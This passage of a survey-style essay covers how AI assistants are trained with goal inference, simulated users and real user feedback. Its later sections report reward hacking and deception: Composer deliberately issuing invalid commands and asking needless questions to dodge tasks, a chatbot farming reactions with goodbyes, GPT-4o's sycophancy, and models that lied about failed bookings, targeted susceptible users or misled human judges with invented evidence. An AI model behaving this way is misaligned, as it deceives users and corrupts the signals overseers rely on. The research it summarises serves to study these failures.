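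*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) replaces the single hidden goal, which has a fixed format, with a set of goals written in ordinary language that can change during the conversation. For example, someone who wants ingredients for a cake may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, then add that it must contain no dairy. The system uses a language model, without additional training, to propose possible sets of goals, discard unlikely ones, and compare the rest in pairs.

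In shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, though language models did most of the scoring. In a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, the difficulty lay in generating the right candidate goal. When the candidates included the right answer, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly found it about 60% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, its accuracy was 33%, no better than answering the question directly. The fixed format in Minecraft guarantees that the true house is always among the possibilities, but when goals are in ordinary language, the assistant may never generate the right one.

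REVOIR has the same problem, since it works with a handful of meanings that a language model suggests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose this approach because methods such as AssistanceZero can't be applied directly to goals and conversations in natural language. Their method isn't designed for tasks in which the person and the assistant both act on the world, as they do in Minecraft.

### Learning about goals without being told them

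AssistanceZero's goal prediction learns from the true house in every training game. Records of real people rarely include what they were trying to do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to infer goals from actions alone. The model proposes several goals $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and its reward is

$$\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(a_{1:t}\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

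where $a_{1:t}$ are the person's actions so far. The reward is high when the proposed goals make those actions likely and are plausible in themselves. The plausibility term $P(m_i)$ matters because the model could otherwise propose that the person wants every object in the house, which would explain almost any action. The last term rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open. Without it, the time saved in simulated household tasks fell from 19.1% to 5.2%.

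Twelve people then did household tasks in a simulator with different helpers. They finished 19.7% faster with a small model trained in this way, but only 2.6% faster with the same model before training. With Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model, they finished 23.4% faster. The standard errors are around 6 percentage points, so the study can't show which of the two better helpers saved more time. Because an existing planner chose the helper's actions in every case, the experiment tested goal inference rather than a complete assistant. MindZero also still needs a human model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal is to take the observed actions.

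### When the person's actions are not informative enough

A builder who acts as if alone may not reveal the goal in time, even to an assistant that reasons perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who are building one of two small shapes. Call them A and B. At a certain point, A needs a block at the side next, while B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially gives A a probability of $b$ and sees the person place a block at the side, its new estimate is

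$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b=0.25$, this is only 0.4, so the robot goes on to build B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B. Someone who wants A therefore can't stop the robot from building B whenever $b$ is below one third.

A pragmatic robot can avoid the problem by expecting someone who wants B to start with the top, and so treating the side block as a signal for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, the best solution takes only one round of reasoning about how each player would respond to the other, and reveals the goal in a single step. They also argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. Milli and Dragan instead measured how often the robot guessed right.

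In Minecraft, the person can break the assistant's blocks, so a wrong guess is usually reversible and mainly wastes effort. But nobody has combined this kind of reasoning with a game as large as this one. Guarantees for large games are also missing. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the number of actions and states, which is efficient for small games but infeasible if each of $10^{400}$ houses counts as a separate state. Their guarantee is also relative to about 63% of the reward that the best pair of policies could achieve.

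Another option is not to infer goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that assistants trained on existing text to increase a programmer's influence over the result raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% compared with a fine-tuned assistant. The programmers were simulated, though, whereas the Minecraft assistant had to help people whose building habits it had never seen.

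## Training language-model assistants with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language-model assistants by having a second model play the user. This simulated user writes the messages a person with a certain goal might send, without showing the assistant the goal itself. The assistant can then learn from how a whole conversation turns out.

### Why rewarding the next reply discourages questions

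Developers who train a chat assistant with RLHF usually score one reply at a time. Suppose someone asks for an article about optimism without saying who will read it. A question about the readers tends to score lower than a finished article, which looks helpful immediately, even if the answer would lead to a much better article. The assistant learns to guess, and the user has to read a draft they can't use and explain what is wrong with it.

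Adding up the scores of all the replies doesn't solve this. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out that an assistant can write an introduction and a conclusion that each score well separately, and still leave the user with an incoherent article. Their method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by how well the conversation is likely to go after it.

### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Training works in five steps:

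1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each reply, the program continues the conversation three times with a simulated user, for up to two more exchanges.
3. The program scores each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reward for that reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. The reward is then

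$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]\approx\frac13\sum_{k=1}^{3}R^*(h,m,f_k\mid g)$$

and the score of a conversation is

$$R^*=S-\min(\lambda n,1)+E$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. $n$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the conversation, a proxy for the user's effort in reading and writing. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token, and the total penalty can't exceed 1. $E$ is engagement, which another language model rates from 0 to 1.

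Suppose a user wants a function that splits a text file into words, and wants to keep every word. The assistant could immediately write code that drops common words such as "the", or it could ask whether to keep them. The table uses invented scores, with $\lambda=0.0005$ and the same engagement for both replies.

| Reply | Continuations ending in correct code | Average tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
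| Guess | 1 of 3 | 800 | 0.33 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.43 |
| Ask | 3 of 3 | 600 | 1.00 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.20 |

Asking scores higher because it leads to correct code more often and saves the user from reading a wrong draft. If the user did want common words removed, guessing would score 1.30 in a 400-token conversation, while asking would still score 1.20. The assistant can't tell which kind of user it has, so training favours the reply that does better on average. With these numbers, guessing is better only if more than about 88% of the users who send this request want common words removed.

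Wu and colleagues compared several rewards on a similar real exchange. A language model that judged only the helpfulness of the next reply rated the guess higher than the question. Both replies scored zero for task success, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward took into account the next two or three exchanges, the question scored much higher than the guess.

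### What CollabLLM achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without a prompt to be proactive and ask clarifying questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes.

| Task and measure | Original model | Proactive prompt | CollabLLM |
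|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers, judged by a model | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Writing: interactivity, judged by a model | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programming: interactivity, judged by a model | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity, judged by a model | 44 | 46 | 60 |

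The paper's headline figure, 18.5% higher task performance, is the average relative gain over the model with the proactive prompt. The gains were 5.1% in writing, 18.2% in programming and 32.0% in maths. These percentages are large partly because the starting scores were low. The 32.0% gain in maths amounts to eight more correct answers out of 200.

The paper also reports a 46.3% gain in interactivity, but for maths it uses the original model as the baseline. Using the proactive prompt as the baseline throughout gives about 44%. This gain is weaker evidence of helpfulness than the task scores are, because the judge gave its top rating to assistants that asked all the relevant questions, and the training reward already included a model's rating of engagement.

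An assistant trained in this way can ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on programming and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a later method that rewrites precise requests to make them vague and trains the assistant to ask only when it needs to.

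In one study, 201 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, though the paper's text doesn't specify which assistant was the baseline. People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the proactive prompt, which often led to unnecessary questions. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model.

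The human ratings are more persuasive than the simulated results because the participants had no part in the training. However, every participant had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study can't show whether a good early question would have let people finish in fewer.

### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (May 2026) proposed measuring a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it serves real people. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, varying only the simulated user. Two language models scored each conversation for helpfulness, and that score was the reward.

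Three of the simulators were ordinary language models given a prompt from CollabLLM that told them to play a user. The fourth was trained on the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, much as the cloned partners in Overcooked were trained on human players' moves.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users. Each request comes with a checklist, and language models check which items a reply satisfies.

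| Simulated user in training | Opening message | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play | Invented | 53.6% |
| Role-play | From a real user | 56.6% |
| Role-play with varied personas | From a real user | 57.7% |
| Trained on real conversations | From a real user | 61.5% |

The assistant trained with the last simulator outperformed the one trained with the simplest role-play by the widest margin in creative writing, role-playing and editing. The two did not differ significantly in maths or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on working out what the user wants.

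In the human test, 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five exchanges and chose the better of two assistants' replies at each exchange. The assistant trained on the simplest role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so training had made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator showed a clear but modest improvement, winning 58.1% against the original (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the role-play assistant (53.4% to 61.1%).

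With the simulator used to train it, the role-play assistant had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who looked only at that score would have expected people to notice a large improvement. With the WildChat simulator, the role-play assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained on real conversations scored 82.5. The developer could have found the problem by testing with a different simulator, without recruiting anyone.

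The human study doesn't isolate the effect of realistic replies, because the two simulators also began conversations differently. The WildChat simulator started from real opening messages, while the simplest role-play simulator generated its own. On WildBench, switching to real openings accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between these two conditions. Real openings may also account for some of the benefit in the human study.

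The result doesn't contradict the CollabLLM user study either. Suh and colleagues borrowed its prompt and writing tasks but used a smaller assistant and a different reward, with no separate terms for task success or the user's effort. Their participants also judged each exchange separately, so a clarifying question could lose a comparison even if it led to a better document later, a problem that multi-turn rewards are meant to solve.

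A further experiment raises doubts about how much looking ahead contributes. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant on single replies, with real conversations as context and no simulator. It satisfied 61.0% of the WildBench checklist items, almost the same as the 61.5% for the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator, and beat all the assistants trained with role-play. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which scores only one reply to a given conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator led by only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Realistic conversations may therefore matter at least as much as multi-turn rewards. The researchers didn't test the single-reply assistant with people.

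### How simulated users differ from real ones

The clearest comparison comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and shopping requests by looking up and changing records. In the study, 451 people played the customer in the test's 165 tasks, and then 31 language models played the same role. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

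| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details such as order numbers at the start, while people waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators politely tried something else. An agent trained with such simulated customers gets little practice in finding missing information or calming someone down.

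The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. The human participants were acting out assigned problems, so they had less reason to be frustrated than a customer whose own flight had been cancelled. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be even larger.

More capable models haven't removed the problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6% with people. The figure for people matches the one Zhou and colleagues got with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the difference comes from a better agent. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 also made an unconvincing user, writing long, heavily hedged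 messages that sounded like an assistant's.

A simulator can also rate the agent too highly, which matters if its ratings serve as a reward. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as the human customers. It overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also much higher than people's. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did, so subtracting the same amount from every rating wouldn't correct them.

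Simulated success rates can be too low on some tasks and too high on others, and these errors can cancel out in the average. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench with an AI agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% with US participants. But with people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Each simulated rate came from just five attempts, so the agent probably failed some tasks all five times by chance, which would explain part of the gap at that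 level.

Results also differed by users' dialect, which the average does not show. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Predictions of success from simulation were typically off by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer relying on simulated users could therefore miss that the agent was serving one group much worse.

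### Simulators trained on real conversations

Suh and colleagues' study provides the best evidence for this remedy because people judged the resulting assistant. Increasing the size of their WildChat simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench score from 60.7% to 64.8%, while using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain.

A second study found a much smaller benefit. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on WildChat to write a private evaluation of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before sending its next message. On separate conversations that people had rated, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size.

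The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several simulators, starting every conversation from a real opening message. The assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench checklist items before training. When a separate judge model supplied the reward, this rose to 39.8% with a prompted simulator, 40.6% with one trained on real conversations, and 41.1% with the one that also wrote evaluations. Using that simulator's own ratings as the reward gave 41.4%. The differences between simulators are about as large as the variation between test runs. Dropping the separate judge brought a more reliable gain by cutting computation by more than half.

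Training a simulator to imitate ordinary chat doesn't prepare it for every task. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write in a human-like way. The agent did worse with these models than with people, apparently because the models struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each customer. An agent's low success rate may therefore mean that the simulator is incompetent rather than realistic.

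Phan and colleagues addressed this by training their simulator, MIMESIS, in stages. It first learned from human conversations, then from a dataset in which users explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for showing 13 difficult behaviours at suitable moments, such as hiding a requirement, changing the request or failing to answer a clarifying question.

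One agent was trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, and both were then tested with nine simulators that neither had encountered in training. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. A further version, which used the simulator's private thoughts to guide the agent during training, averaged 31.1. These results are good evidence that the agent hadn't merely adapted to one simulator. But all nine test users were language models, and some may share the unrealistic patience that the training was supposed to correct.

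*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained against a second model that kept learning to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. Real users still scored far better than the simulator on the measures it was trained to improve.

### Varied simulators and tests with people

Giving simulated users different personalities is cheaper than collecting conversations. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, adding users who were impatient, made typing errors or went off topic raised the WildBench score by only 1.1 points over role-play with real openings, a difference too small to rule out chance. According to Phan and colleagues, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success by searching for personas that behaved like people and could still complete the task. Training on conversations with these personas made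 agents more robust.

Hand-written personalities may also leave out the people whom simulators already represent badly. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instead trains a model to write descriptions of particular users. Simulators given these descriptions reproduced people's behaviour more faithfully, and preserved more of the variety among real users, than simulators given descriptions written by GPT-5.5. Simulating a group better should help an assistant learn to serve it, but confirming this requires testing the assistant with members of that group.

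People can't replace simulated users for all of training. One of Suh and colleagues' training runs used about 100,000 conversations. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 per conversation, and at that rate 100,000 conversations with people would cost $1 million.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the ranking holds. Kulveit and colleagues add that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias. Tests with real people can't improve an assistant by themselves, but they can keep developers from choosing which one to release based on a misleading score. Suh and colleagues' test exposed such a score for the role-play assistant, whose 20-point gain in simulation made no detectable difference to people.

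A single test at the end may come too late, because the assistant changes during training and can lead the simulator into situations missing from its data, as an agent can with a clone in Overcooked. Suh and colleagues propose periodically collecting new human conversations and retraining the simulator on them. They also suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing it for only a few messages, so that errors have less time to build up. But if training covers only the next one or two exchanges, the assistant may never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later. Neither proposal has been tested on an assistant. The new human conversations could also be used to train the assistant directly.

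## Learning from the feedback of real users

People who use a deployed assistant rate its replies, correct them, rephrase their requests, edit its work, or give up. Developers can train on these reactions without recruiting anyone or simulating a user. But a reaction reflects what someone thought of a reply at the time, and people can like a reply that doesn't help them.

### Signals and what else they could mean

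Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is anything else the user does that suggests how good the reply was.

| What the user does | How developers train on it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or adds an emoji | A classifier learns to predict the rating, and its prediction becomes a reward | The reply was flattering, or granted a harmful request |
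| Corrects the reply or asks for more | A model rewrites the reply using the comment, and the assistant learns to prefer the rewrite | The user has thought of something new |
| Rephrases the request | The earlier reply counts as a bad example | The request was unclear |
| Accepts, rejects or edits a suggestion | Accepted or surviving work earns a reward, and rejected work loses some | The user hasn't noticed a mistake yet |
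| Leaves | A classifier learns to predict whether the user will continue | The user got what they needed |

Users rarely give explicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot.

Implicit feedback is much more common than explicit feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as asking for more detail. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.3% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

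Finding this feedback automatically is harder than one might expect from these percentages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn in just over a hundred conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

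They also found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. People often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so a developer who simply rewards praised replies will also reward some that should have been refusals.

### From complaints to better answers

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). When a user complains about a reply, the model rewrites it using the complaint, and the rewrite and the original become a training pair. The model then trains to increase

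$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,u)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,u)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the request, $y^+$ is the rewrite and $y^-$ is the original reply. A language model writes $u$, a summary of the user's preferences, from their earlier conversations. $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ also turns reward differences into preferences in RLHF. The expression grows as training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original reply. The constant $\beta$ controls how sharply the model separates the two replies.

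Many requests get no follow-up. For each of these, the model writes 64 replies, and an existing reward model scores them using the summary of the user's preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the pair. For example, if someone has often asked for statistics, a reply that includes them should score higher.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, the small model behind CollabLLM, on conversations between 1,268 users and ChatGPT. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its replies with new ones from Llama. The users' complaints were about the original replies, so some may not have applied to the new ones.

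They then held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original replies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Model | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Trained on new replies written without the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
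| Trained on rewrites that used the complaint | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Trained with rewards that ignored the user's history | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Trained with rewards that used the user's history | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Replies written without the user's complaint raised the overall score by 13.8 points, and using the complaint added another 5.7. A user's history mainly helped the model fit its replies to that user.

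In a small human study, ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They didn't compare RLHI with the versions that left out user feedback, so the study can't show how much the feedback contributed.

RLHI also depended heavily on a filter that used a reward model to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original reply. In the evaluation based on real users' conversations, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it.

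Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback in that experiment came from simulated users, which used human annotators' labels to identify the wrong step in a solution. Few real users could locate an error so reliably.

Liu and colleagues had less success with users' complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini to write better replies to requests from real conversations, then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those replies. The table shows the models' scores on two benchmarks after training on WildChat. MT-Bench contains 80 short two-turn questions written by people, and WildBench contains longer, more complex requests.

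| Training replies | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench but hurt both on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. With LMSYS conversations, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

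A likely reason is that the rewrite answers a request the user hadn't made yet. Suppose someone asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. A model trained to give the labelled chart in response to the first message learns to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing can help when a question is short and vague, but it may get in the way of following a request that already spells out what the user wants. A reward model given only the user's first message scored the rewrite above a fresh answer just 19% of the time, and only 48% of the time even when it was also given the complaint.

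The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues also found little benefit without their filter, which would have removed many rewrites of this kind. Users' complaints are useful as training data, but only with a separate filter to select which ones to learn from.

### Training on live use

Both of those studies used old conversations. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on what its users are doing now. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

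$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The learning method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Each round takes up to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

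Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part of a realistic simulation to model, and that training on live use makes this modelling unnecessary. They can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no margins of error for these small changes.

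Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. CollabLLM's training was meant to encourage such questions, but Composer was using them to avoid the task.

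The Composer team argues that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible when the code doesn't run, but users can object only to problems they notice. Cursor discovered the agent's excessive questions by monitoring how often it edited code.

In ordinary conversation, users have even less to check a reply against. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would get a Love reaction, then used its predictions to reward a chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions, each on at least a million live prompts.

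| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the higher weight on Love, it sometimes did so turn after turn. Both versions trained for Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their helpfulness scores, from a separate reward model, fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

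The reward model predicted users' reactions accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. Yet the chatbot became less helpful as it received more of these reactions. The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra reactions per 100,000 replies, so nearly all users gave no sign of whether they liked the change.

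Meta has also trained chatbots to keep people talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned from their rankings. The researchers found users' own reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. They predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but used these predictions only for selecting training examples.

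Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on user conversations rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly changed. Its replies were also full of emojis. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying users.

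This precaution protects engagement, but engagement is a doubtful measure of benefit because it would also rise if people spent more time with a chatbot than they later wished they had.

### Approval without benefit

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

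OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't test the changes separately afterward, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. An earlier company statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

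The usual safeguards failed for a similar reason. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a trial that measures approval can't detect behaviour aimed too much at winning approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, though, and released the update because of the positive user data.

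Experiments with simulated users suggest that the problem can go well beyond flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly had a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B, talk to simulated users and then trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They tried four situations:

- Users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, wanted encouragement. The model learned to give it.
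- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and would rate the conversation higher if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree with even extreme views.

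The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not surprising that the model learned to behave badly. In a more informative experiment, only 2% of the users in the first situation were susceptible, and the other 98% gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward because it gets good ratings from both groups. It also worked when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

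Such behaviour is hard to detect from average scores. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

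These results show that a developer can't rely on the good sense of most users to protect the rest. All the users were simulated, so the results don't measure how often real ratings would reward such behaviour.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had people judge the work of 7-billion-parameter models trained to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and another trained on judgments of similar answers. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how people checked code in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

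| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the work | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The work itself hardly became more accurate. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed the few tests people wrote for them. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more, so they hadn't become careless.

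Today's models are far more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues studied, and the study's participants would have caught more errors with more time. But users of a real assistant often spend less than three minutes checking an answer, and unlike the participants, they get no bonus for judging it correctly.

### Checking the result instead of the reply

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which for programs meant passing every test for a problem (34 on average). These models got better at their tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The misleading behaviour therefore came from what the reward did not check, and was not an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning.

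This is good evidence for hidden tests, which Laidlaw and colleagues also propose as a way to remove the incentive to deceive in assistance games. But the two simplest tests were also hidden from the model, and it still learned to write wrong programs that passed them. Tests have to cover what the user needs, and nobody can write such tests for most advice.

Another option is to ask for feedback once the outcome is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare what a user expects after a conversation with what then happens:

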